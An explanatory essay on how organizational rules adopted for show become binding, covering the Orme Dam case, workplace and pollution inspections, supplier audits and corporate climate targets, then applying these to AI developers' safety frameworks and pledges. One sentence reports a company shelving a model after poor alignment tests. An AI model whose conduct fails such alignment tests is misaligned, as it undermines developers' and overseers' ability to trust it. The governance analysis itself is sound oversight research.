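# How governance rules adopted for show become binding, and whether AI safety commitments can

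## Rules adopted for show and rules that shape practice

Organizations of every kind have written policies, review committees and safety procedures. Some of these govern what the organization does. Others exist mainly because regulators, funders, customers or employees expect them, and managers carry on much as they would without them. Sociologists call adoption ceremonial when an organization takes on a policy or structure for the legitimacy it brings, without putting it into practice, and substantive when the organization puts what it adopts into practice. Legitimacy is the acceptance an organization gets from those it depends on because its affairs appear to be in proper order.

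Researchers have closely followed several cases in which people inside or outside an organization took a neglected rule, adopted for show, and turned it into one that changed the organization's decisions. This change is called recoupling. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence, because much of what restrains the companies building the most capable systems began as policies those companies wrote for themselves.

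### Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

The idea goes back to two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why formal structure kept spreading when it did so little to coordinate work. By formal structure they meant the organization chart and the goals and policies that link its offices. The usual explanation was that organizations have it because it coordinates work efficiently, but field researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules, many decisions had no effect, and evaluation systems were too vague to coordinate much.

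Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations depend on approval as well as on output. Lenders, governments, courts, customers and employees share ideas about what a proper organization should have, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted whatever their effect on results, though a myth in this sense can be true. Adopting the expected structures makes an organization look prudent and helps it get money and support, while an organization without them can be accused of negligence. In one of their examples, an organization needs No Smoking signs to avoid that accusation, or in the extreme case closure of the building by the state, whether or not anyone enforces the rule. They also listed safety departments and economic forecasts. Forecasts help to persuade investors even if no one reads them, and they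 let managers show after a failure that they had followed a sound procedure.

The structures an organization is expected to adopt then conflict with its work. They cost money, and they are general while the work is particular. A required curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room, and a federal safety inspector may hold up an urgent delivery. Different groups also expect contradictory things. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and found a problem with each. An organization that refuses the structures loses the support they bring. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off will soon disappoint the people it deals with. Managers who admit that the structure does not fit the work destroy the legitimacy they adopted it to get, and managers who promise reform concede that the present structure is defective.

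Organizations tend to maintain a lasting gap between their formal policy and what they do, which is called decoupling. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not look at it closely. They state goals vaguely and lose interest in figures that would show whether anyone is meeting them. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection, meaning checking by someone with a right of access and some power to impose consequences, can expose the gap, so managers keep inspections few and ritualized. In place of checking, people rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith", the assumption that everyone is doing the job as described. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also accept credentials at face value, partly because that makes for steadier relations than checking would.

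Researchers disagree about how deliberate decoupling is. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, describes it as a conscious disconnect and concludes that organizations that decouple must avoid close inspection or face exposure as frauds. Meyer and Rowan thought the participants' good faith was in no way fraudulent, since people who commit themselves to the facade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. The answer matters for enforcement, because people running a policy they know to be deceptive will presumably resist anyone who tries to enforce it, whereas an enforcer already has allies if half the staff believe in the policy.

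Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling in work whose output is hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn a bad one, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. They added that this difficulty can change, because people can redefine what counts as good output and, with it, how much right anyone has to inspect. Their 1977 paper was theoretical. They argued from illustrations and ended by proposing studies that might test the theory.

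### Recoupling, and a failure that resembles decoupling

Meyer and Rowan presented the loose arrangement as a stable solution. Recoupling happens when the arrangement proves less stable than they suggested, and practice comes to follow a policy it used to ignore.

An organization can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling. They argue that growing pressure for accountability has made it more common and more consequential than failure to follow policy. Its harmful effects include increasingly complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from the organization's core goals. Stricter compliance would not fix this problem, so it needs a different remedy. For example, an AI company might run every test its policy promises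 and still miss a danger because the tests cannot detect it.

### The Bureau of Reclamation and Orme Dam

An early case of recoupling comes from the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the American West. Espeland (1994) reconstructed it in *Legally Mediated Identity* from interviews, archives and a year working as a social analyst on the bureau's study of a dam.

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1970. It required federal agencies to write a public environmental impact statement before doing anything that might significantly affect the environment. The statement had to compare the consequences of several alternatives, including doing nothing, but the agency did not have to choose the least damaging one. Congress did not rewrite any agency's mission or create a powerful new regulator to police the results, so an agency could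 have treated the law as paperwork.

At first, on Espeland's account, bureau officials regarded the law as a minor loophole to plug. "How were we supposed to know that this law would matter?" one manager asked her. For decades the bureau's engineers had promoted Orme Dam, at the meeting of the Salt and Verde rivers in central Arizona, which would have flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai people lived. The bureau never mentioned the Yavapai in its reports during the first thirty years of planning, or in its first impact statement on the wider water project, in 1972.

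Litigation and its consequences changed their minds. Environmental groups found that they could use impact statements against the agency, and the courts forced agencies to hire new kinds of employees to prepare them. In 1976 the bureau produced its first statement devoted to Orme Dam, which included its first analysis of how the dam would affect the Yavapai. Outside consultants did that analysis, and it was remarkably bad. They reasoned that the tribe would probably survive this forced removal because it had survived earlier ones. The statement helped mobilize the opposition, and the bureau later rescinded it. In 1978 officials started again with the largest, most expensive and most complicated study the bureau had ever conducted.

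Planners, biologists, sociologists and decision experts ran the new study, in an agency that engineers had dominated since 1902. Dobbin (1999), reviewing *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland's later book about the case, contrasts the engineers, who had championed the dam on its technical merits for forty years, with the newcomers, whose training had taught them that reaching consensus was a political matter. The newcomers' job was to carry out the law inside an agency hostile to it, so they needed some authority of their own. They built a formal method for comparing plans that put costs, social effects and the public's stated preferences into numbers. Earlier planners had often left out information that was hard to quantify or bad for the dam, which NEPA now prohibited.

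In November 1981 the Interior Secretary, James Watt, passed over Orme Dam in favor of a package of other dams. Espeland judges that Orme would surely have gone ahead if NEPA had not required the bureau to prepare alternatives. That may slightly overstate the law's part. Congress had allowed for "suitable alternatives" to Orme when it authorized the project in 1968, before NEPA existed, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's official history, *Reclamation and Arizona*. The Yavapai also ran a campaign that included a three-day, 32-mile march to the state capitol in September. McCool, in another review titled *The Struggle for Water*, credits both the tribe and the bureau's "number-crunching bureaucrats". One case cannot settle how much each contributed, but the bureau had been allowed to look for an alternative for ten years before it began the study that produced one.

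The law still had force afterwards. Opponents sued over the replacement plan, particularly its proposed Cliff Dam, arguing that the Bureau of Reclamation had violated its obligations under NEPA. According to the bureau, the suit ran for two years, until Arizona's congressional delegation and a coalition of environmental groups agreed in June 1987 to drop Cliff Dam as well.

Some of the Yavapai thought the new procedures misrepresented them. The study put land they considered priceless on the same scale as flood control, and it had no good way to account for a broken promise. In a later article, *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2000), Espeland argued that the bureau's decision models brought more groups into its decisions while strictly controlling how those groups could express their values. The rule came to bind the agency, but it still did not serve some of the people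 it affected well. It was also a statute, so opponents could go to court over it. Most of the commitments AI companies have made did not initially give opponents that option.

### The AI structures in question

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These frameworks usually consist of if-then rules. The developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. It promises that if a model crosses the threshold, it will add stronger protections before going further, for instance tighter security against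 theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests. The first RSP also committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, though the company has revised the policy several times since.

Safety committees and boards, inside a company or attached to it, have the job of overseeing decisions of this kind. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left it that September, when the company said the committee had authority to delay the release of a model. Anthropic instead created a trust with the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

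Companies have also made voluntary pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Neither set of promises came with a penalty for breaking it.

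Critics call some of these arrangements ceremonial, and their reasons fit Meyer and Rowan's account fairly closely. A company gains legitimacy with legislators and its own worried employees on the day it publishes a framework, whatever it does later. Typically the same company writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result, and it can amend the rule if the result is inconvenient. Competition puts the rules in conflict with the work, since a company that delays a release loses money and market position. The first RSP left the standards for its most dangerous classes of model for Anthropic to write later, which looks a good deal like a promise of reform. Outsiders also cannot easily tell by looking at an AI model whether the developer took the care it promised, which makes the model more like the high school graduate than the car. None of this proves that any particular framework is for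 show. Sincere and insincere companies can publish the same document, and it may be impossible to tell them apart until a test result stands in the way of a release the company badly wants.

Research on other organizations suggests four ways a rule adopted for show can come to shape practice. Inspectors may begin to check whether anyone follows it. New staff may take it seriously, as happened at the Bureau of Reclamation and later at a post-communist government agency. People may cite the organization's written words against it until those words become hard to ignore. Or journalists, researchers and campaigners may scrutinize compliance from outside, with no right of access or power to punish.

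## What makes a commitment binding

Each of these routes should end in a binding constraint, which is a rule that changes what decision-makers do when they would otherwise act differently. The rule has to forbid something they want to do or require something they would rather skip. Someone has to notice if they disobey, and both breaking the rule and rewriting it have to leave them worse off than obeying it.

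Suppose a company would gain *g* by releasing a model that its own policy says to hold back. If it breaks the policy, there is a probability *p* that someone who can hurt the company finds out, and the company then loses *c* in fines, customers or staff. Its own people may also dislike breaking a rule they believe in, whether or not anyone finds out, which adds a loss of *a*. The average loss from a breach is therefore *a* + *pc*. The company could instead amend the policy before the release, at a loss of *r*. The policy prevents the release only if *g* is smaller than both *a* + *pc* and *r*.

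A rule is only as strong as the cheaper of two ways around it, breaching it or amending it. Suppose a breach would cost a company $500 million if discovered, has a one in ten chance of discovery, and would not much bother anyone inside. The expected cost of a breach is then about $50 million. If amending the policy would cost $5 million in bad press, the company will amend it to make a release worth $20 million. Doubling the penalty for a breach would not change that decision.

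Force in this sense comes in degrees, and frequent violations don't prove that a rule has none. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes compliance, conduct that matches a rule, from effectiveness, the desired change in conduct that the rule causes. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles has failed to meet federal air standards for decades, but the number of days a year it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala attributes part of that improvement to the Clean Air Act.

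### Why a good record proves little

People who assess commitments tend not to ask whether keeping them conflicts with what the party would have done anyway. By the 1990s a group of scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people had supposed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but disputed that conclusion. They imagined a school board member investigating whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and to fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either place. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.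 States also choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may mean only that the treaties require little.

Downs and colleagues therefore proposed looking at a treaty's depth, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by going back to high tariffs for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, a rule that requires a larger change in behavior needs stronger enforcement.

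The scholars being criticized, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, thought most breaches come from vague wording, governments being unable to comply, or changed circumstances. On that view, consultation and practical help do more good than punishment. This is probably right about many breaches. An AI company, for example, might miss a promised test because it has too few people able to run it. But consultation and help are less useful when a party understands the rule, could follow it and badly wants not to. A company writing its own safety policy also has more freedom than a state to choose easy commitments, because a state has to negotiate the text with other states.

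### Law, costly exit and acceptance

A rule can bind an organization by law, when a court or regulator can punish a breach or order the organization to comply. When no law applies, a rule can still bind if abandoning it would damage the organization's reputation, break a contract or drive off staff. A rule can also bind because the people inside the organization accept it.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described what it means to accept a rule in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and called this attitude "the internal point of view". *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) explains that people accept a rule when they intend to follow it, criticize others who do not, and treat such criticism as legitimate. They do not have to think the rule morally right. Hart allowed that people might accept rules out of long-term self-interest, inherited habit or a wish to do as others do, and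 Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. A compliance officer who insists on a safety review because that is the job has accepted the rule in this sense, even without believing in it. Hart contrasted this attitude with that of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys only to avoid sanctions.

Any of these can exist without the others. People accept the rule that men take off their hats in church, one of Shapiro's examples, though no law requires it. The National Environmental Policy Act was already law when Bureau of Reclamation managers still saw it as a loophole to plug, and it had very little acceptance then.

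Costly exit alone may not make an organization follow its commitments. If a funder asks to see a plan, it is expensive not to have one, but ignoring the plan may cost nothing. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic plans. About 93 had a plan or were writing their first, often because a foundation, donor or government contract required it. Some had come to believe fervently in planning, while others struggled or failed to carry out their plans.

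In the 1990s, Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, which came close to being an experiment on law and acceptance. Raustiala reports that most residents hardly changed how they drove. The share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, and most of those drivers were from out of state. It seems that informal norms governed the majority, while the legal limit had been restraining a small group who did not share them. Bad roads and the memory of the old limit may also have kept speeds down.

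### Three awkward cases

A safety policy that has blocked nothing in three years may still be binding. The situation it covers may not have arisen, or staff may have stopped proposing projects they know it would block. But the company may also have set the threshold where it would never matter. Nobody can tell from the record alone which explanation is right, so a single real conflict, such as the one that ended with OpenAI shelving a model in September 2026 after poor alignment tests, is better evidence of whether a policy binds than years of quiet compliance.

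Practice can also match a rule for reasons unrelated to it. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance appeared nearly perfect until evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Raustiala's other example is the collapse of the Soviet economy, which cut pollution so far that the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties without taking any action. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that the Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts from 1990, before the collapse, so Russia had already made huge reductions. Toy suppliers whose working conditions improved partly because labour was short may be a similar case. Compliance in these cases did not show that the rules had force. Raustiala expected breaches to return when the post-Soviet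 economies recovered, and until then the treaties would not have conflicted with what anyone wanted.

The third case is a statute that officials barely enforce. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for racial and gender bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law of its kind in the world. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department ineffective. The reasons included problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Cunningham and Witt (2026), also practicing lawyers, call the enforcement gaps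 significant.

An employer that obeys such a law may be cautious or may think the audits are a good idea, but the chance of a penalty is not much of the reason. By the definition, Local Law 144 has been at best a weak constraint, despite being law. Unlike a voluntary pledge, though, it lets officials begin enforcement at any time without any employer's agreement, and DLA Piper advised employers to prepare in case they do.

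### Closing the gap from the policy side

Recoupling closes the gap between policy and practice by changing practice to match the policy. An organization can also close the gap by weakening the rule to fit what it already does, or by dropping the rule.

Corporate climate targets show how common this may be. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 firms' targets for cutting emissions by 2020, using the firms' reports to CDP, a disclosure platform. They found that 633 firms had met their targets and 88 had missed. The other 320 firms' targets had disappeared, with no outcome disclosed by 2021. Some of these firms had apparently replaced them with more ambitious targets for later dates, and others seem to have dropped theirs silently. The researchers could calculate the results of the absolute targets that disappeared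 from the firms' own emissions figures, and found that 63 percent would have been missed.

A firm that drops its target no longer has a gap between policy and practice on that target, so measuring only that gap would not reveal a problem. Firms that openly missed their targets also faced few consequences. Jiang and colleagues found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings, press sentiment or shareholder proposals, although announcing the targets had improved both ratings and press sentiment. The media covered three of the 88 failures, all at firms that had acknowledged the failure themselves.

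Headlines reported the failure at two of those three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz. In the days around the articles, their shares fell by roughly 4 and 6 percent respectively, relative to expected returns, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are limited evidence, but if the pattern is real, a firm that admits failure does worse than one that goes quiet.

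Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms there may feel more pressure to hit their targets, which would make dropping a target less damaging than missing it. That would match the case of the amended release policy, in that pressure made it more damaging to break a commitment but no more damaging to rewrite it.

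So a smaller gap between policy and practice is not enough to show that a rule has gained force. The policy may have moved instead of the practice, or the practice might have moved without the policy. Not every revision weakens a policy, since some thresholds turn out to be badly chosen, and a firm that replaces an easy 2020 target with a hard 2030 one may have tightened its policy. A reasonable check is to compare the new text with what the organization was already doing or planning when it made the change. If the new text would have forbidden none of it, the rule has stopped constraining anything for the time being. Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP also raises this possibility.

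### Practices without policies

Some organizations seem reluctant to write formal policies, which would be odd if policies were always this easy to drop. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, observes that decoupling theory assumes outsiders cannot see what an organization really does, although many practices are now visible. Desai argues that organizations under conflicting pressures may then reverse the usual pattern by carrying out a practice while avoiding a formal policy on it, which keeps expectations low and leaves them free to change the practice or stop.

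The test used a nationwide panel of police agencies and their policies on community policing. *Community Policing*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, defines the term as officers building and maintaining relationships with residents and community leaders. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have formal policies on them, but the link was weaker where agencies faced competing demands, as Desai had predicted. This pattern fits the motive but doesn't prove it, since an agency caught between hostile groups might also lack a policy because nobody could agree on the wording.

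If the interpretation is right, though, managers behave as if a written policy constrains them even before anyone tries to enforce it. They can let an unwritten practice lapse without telling anyone, but to abandon a written one they have to break or amend the policy, and critics can point to either. An AI developer might test every new model for dangerous capabilities without promising to test the next one. Until the tests became inconvenient, outsiders would see no difference between that developer and one that had promised.

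Climate targets look like a counterexample, since 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025 (Jones 2026, *Emission Impossible*). The difference may be that residents can see for themselves whether officers still come to neighborhood meetings, while hardly anyone looked up what had happened to the 2020 targets. If so, writing a commitment down matters mainly when someone can check whether it is kept.

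Desai also tested whether powerful stakeholders could push agencies to adopt policies more aggressively as the practices became common, and found no support for the idea. One null result from policing is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against a plan to let good safety practices spread through an industry before asking for written promises.

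## Inspection and enforcement

Unlike residents at a neighborhood meeting, an inspector has a right to see the records and some power to punish violations they reveal. Both threaten decoupling, which depends on people trusting, without checking, that staff follow the rules. In the earlier example of a company that wants to release a model against its own policy, inspection raises *p*, the chance that someone finds the breach. An inspector who can levy fines or shut a plant also raises *c*, the company's loss if the breach is found.

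Inspection has much less effect on *r*, the cost of rewriting the rule. This hardly matters in most of the cases below, because a legislature or a large customer wrote the rule and the inspected organization could not amend it. AI developers can amend their own frameworks, so inspection alone would probably do less to bind them than these cases suggest.

### What a visit from an inspector changes

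The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators often send inspectors to workplaces that have just had accidents, and injury rates tend to fall after a sudden rise whether or not anyone visits. Random selection avoids this problem. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not picked, matched by industry, region and number of employees.

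The inspected firms went on to have 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the others and 26 percent lower injury costs. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no detectable harm to employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as though the inspection caused injuries.

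Levine (2012) listed the limits of these results in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. The firms were all single-site employers in high-hazard industries with at least ten employees, and one agency did all the inspections. The comparison also misses any effect on firms that improved safety because they feared an inspection but never had one. It can't separate the effect of fearing penalties from the effect of receiving advice. Some owners may have fixed a hazard simply because an inspector pointed it out, in which case they needed information more than enforcement.

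A larger trial of the federal program, covering 13,251 workplaces that entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010, found a smaller effect at first. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, over four years the workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. That result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces chosen, and within three years they visited about a quarter of those not chosen, so the difference in inspections between the two groups was smaller than planned. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. An ordinary safety inspection probably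 does some good, but not a great deal.

The choice of which workplaces to inspect also matters. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that also suggests targeting matters. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

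The regulator concentrated its discretionary inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most.

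### Self-policing with a regulator nearby

Most of these studies concern legal duties. Short and Toffel's 2010 study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, is closer to voluntary commitments. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel used a matched sample of facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act to test whether those that committed to police themselves in this way later did better in inspections.

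Facilities that made the commitment without a direct threat from the regulator became more likely to have inspections that found no violations. Those that committed after a direct threat showed no significant improvement. Facilities in heavily inspected industries were more likely to follow through on the commitment.

Frequent inspection helped and threats did not, though both are forms of pressure. Short and Toffel use "surveillance" to mean that regulators visit an industry often, so any facility in it can expect an inspection. When regulators make threats, they warn particular facilities to expect penalties unless they act. Short and Toffel argue that explicit threats can undermine people's own willingness to comply. A simpler possible explanation is that a manager can meet the demand behind a threat by signing up, whereas routine inspections continue afterward.

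The commitment helped least at facilities with poor compliance records, which improved more slowly after committing than their matched controls did. For these facilities, it may have been largely ceremonial.

These comparisons are limited because regulators did not assign threats at random. They presumably threaten plants they already suspect, and a plant that volunteers unprompted may have been planning to improve anyway. Matching can only remove differences that appear in the records. Also, a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not establish that the effects differ between threatened and unthreatened plants. The estimate for the threatened group might simply be noisier.

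### Audits that factories learned to fool

Regular inspections can miss violations. In the mid-1990s, after fatal factory fires and a campaign over working conditions, Swedish toy retailers adopted codes of conduct for their Chinese suppliers and began auditing them. *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014) studied four of these suppliers in 2004 and again in 2009. Each time, experienced local interviewers spoke to more than 100 workers, unannounced and outside the factory gates, where managers could not listen. They checked compliance with eight requirements found in both the retailers' codes and Chinese labor law.

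| Requirement | Suppliers in violation, 2004 | Suppliers in violation, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| At most six working days a week | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Minimum wage | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Health and safety education | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| No workers under 16 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Copy of the employment contract | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
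| Accident and pension insurance | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

By 2004 the suppliers were already being audited, but they maintained the gap between the rules and their practices by deceiving the auditors, who mostly saw what managers had prepared for them. Managers told workers what to say, paid them for the right answers and punished them for wrong ones. They also hid part of the workforce during visits and forged time cards, salary lists and contracts.

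By 2009 all four suppliers met six of the eight requirements. Hours were still too long in the busy season before Christmas, but they had fallen from between 80 and 100 a week to about 65 at three of the factories and as many as 76 at the fourth. Auditing had also become more intensive. Top Toy, the largest of the retailers, doubled its auditing staff. An industry-wide program called ICTI CARE began certifying factories in 2004, and many retailers promised that they would soon buy only from participating factories. A supplier that failed could then expect more difficulty finding a less demanding customer.

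Buyers and auditors had also learned to expect cheating, and they often punished attempts to deceive them more severely than breaches of the code. A factory manager is therefore better off showing the real time cards if admitting to long hours leads to a plan for shortening them, while forging the cards would lose the factory its orders.

Some cheating continued. One supplier that had been honest with auditors in 2004 was forging time cards in 2009 to hide overtime. Another had stopped coaching its workers and hiding some of them, but had begun letting people take work home at night for piece rates.

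Other things had changed besides auditing. Guangdong's economy had grown quickly and labor had become scarce. Workers at one factory with 700 employees reported that about ten people left every day, so managers had to offer better conditions to keep staff. China had tightened its labor law, and managers thought workers knew more about their rights, partly because of the internet. Egels-Zandén calls improvement from such causes "accidental" recoupling, but four factories are too few to tell how much of the improvement was accidental. All the managers interviewed credited the buyers' demands, but representatives of the retailers were present at factory visits, which gave the managers a reason to say so.

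The sample was also favorable. In 2004 the retailers had picked nine suppliers as their best. Five were missing from the second study, some because the retailers had changed suppliers or the businesses had reorganized. The remaining four may have been those that coped best with the codes.

The broader evidence that Egels-Zandén cites is less encouraging. Locke and colleagues studied Nike's ratings of 800 supplier factories in 51 countries. Although Nike had invested heavily in audits, almost half of the factories did not change, 36 percent got worse and only about 20 percent got better. Nike's own auditors produced the ratings, and other research had found problems with the quality of company audits. If the auditors got better at spotting violations, a factory's score could also fall while its conditions stayed the same. Even so, the Nike data cover far more factories than the toy study,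 and they make it hard to argue that auditing suppliers usually works.

Of the code's requirements, the limits on working hours conflicted most directly with what the buyers themselves wanted. According to factory managers, buyers often changed delivery dates and order sizes and then fined suppliers for late delivery. The buyers who audited overtime therefore also made it expensive to limit, and ICTI CARE's rules did not cover purchasing. Suppliers complied least where the code would have cost them most, as the calculation of costs and penalties would predict.

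### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The toy factories had to deceive their auditors, but polluting plants in Gujarat could often buy the audit results they wanted. Since 1996, a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which takes readings and sends a report to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors.

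In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked the auditors' readings by sending technical staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat them at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. For airborne particles, auditors working under the usual system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay in a narrow band just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

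Many auditors had probably not taken the readings at all. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified regularly, barred them from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their license for false reports. But an honest auditor would still find it harder to get hired again.

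The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent staff made unannounced repeat visits to check a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the checks more closely earned more.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the same people could evidently do the job properly when they had an incentive to. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the independent readings.

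The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once, so plants had reason to worry about an honest report.

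Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. They expected each change to depend on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and higher pay without repeat checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. Someone who copied only the cheapest part of the package might see very little of the improvement.

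### Inspecting an organization's own controls

Inspectors can compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, but much of what organizations promise is harder to measure, and inspectors can seldom watch the work for long. They can instead inspect the procedures an organization uses to check itself, an approach called system-based regulation.

The Dutch healthcare inspectorate began trying this in 2011 with six organizations that volunteered: two hospitals, two mental healthcare providers, one elderly care provider and one provider of care for people with disabilities. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) followed the project and reported on it in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*. Inspectors spent a day at each organization and began by asking how its managers knew they were in control. They wanted to know how managers identified risks, who checked whether staff followed the rules, and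 what happened when a check found a problem.

One hospital had about 1,100 written protocols but no procedure for finding out whether nurses could locate the right one. A mental care provider's board had ambitious plans, but managers did not know how to make sure anyone carried them out. The disability organization had not yet put sexual abuse on its list of risks. Most of the organizations made plans and acted on them but did not systematically check the results or correct what went wrong, though a conventional inspector might have found each of these policies in good order.

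When the researchers returned over the following year, all six had improved their management systems. The elderly care provider had set up a safety group and scored each department's risks, and managers elsewhere had used the inspectorate's verdict to push for changes they wanted. The inspectorate had imposed no penalties, so being asked the right question seems to have been enough to prompt the improvements.

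It was also a very favorable case. The organizations had volunteered and were known as fast learners, and there was no comparison group. Most of the evidence concerns better procedures, and there is little on whether patients became safer. The researchers also took part in the inspections, and de Bree had advised on the method. They could not tell whether the changes would last without further visits. They also warned that inspectors would need quite different skills, because finding a gap in a control system and convincing a board that it exists takes more judgment than checking off a list of requirements.

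### What an inspector of an AI developer would need

So far, outside reviewers have mostly been able to check AI developers only when invited. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how an independent reviewer could assess whether a company follows its own framework. It leaves open who should do the review, what they may see, how much they publish and how their findings affect a release. A company that decides all of this itself is in much the same position as a plant in Gujarat that chooses its own auditor.

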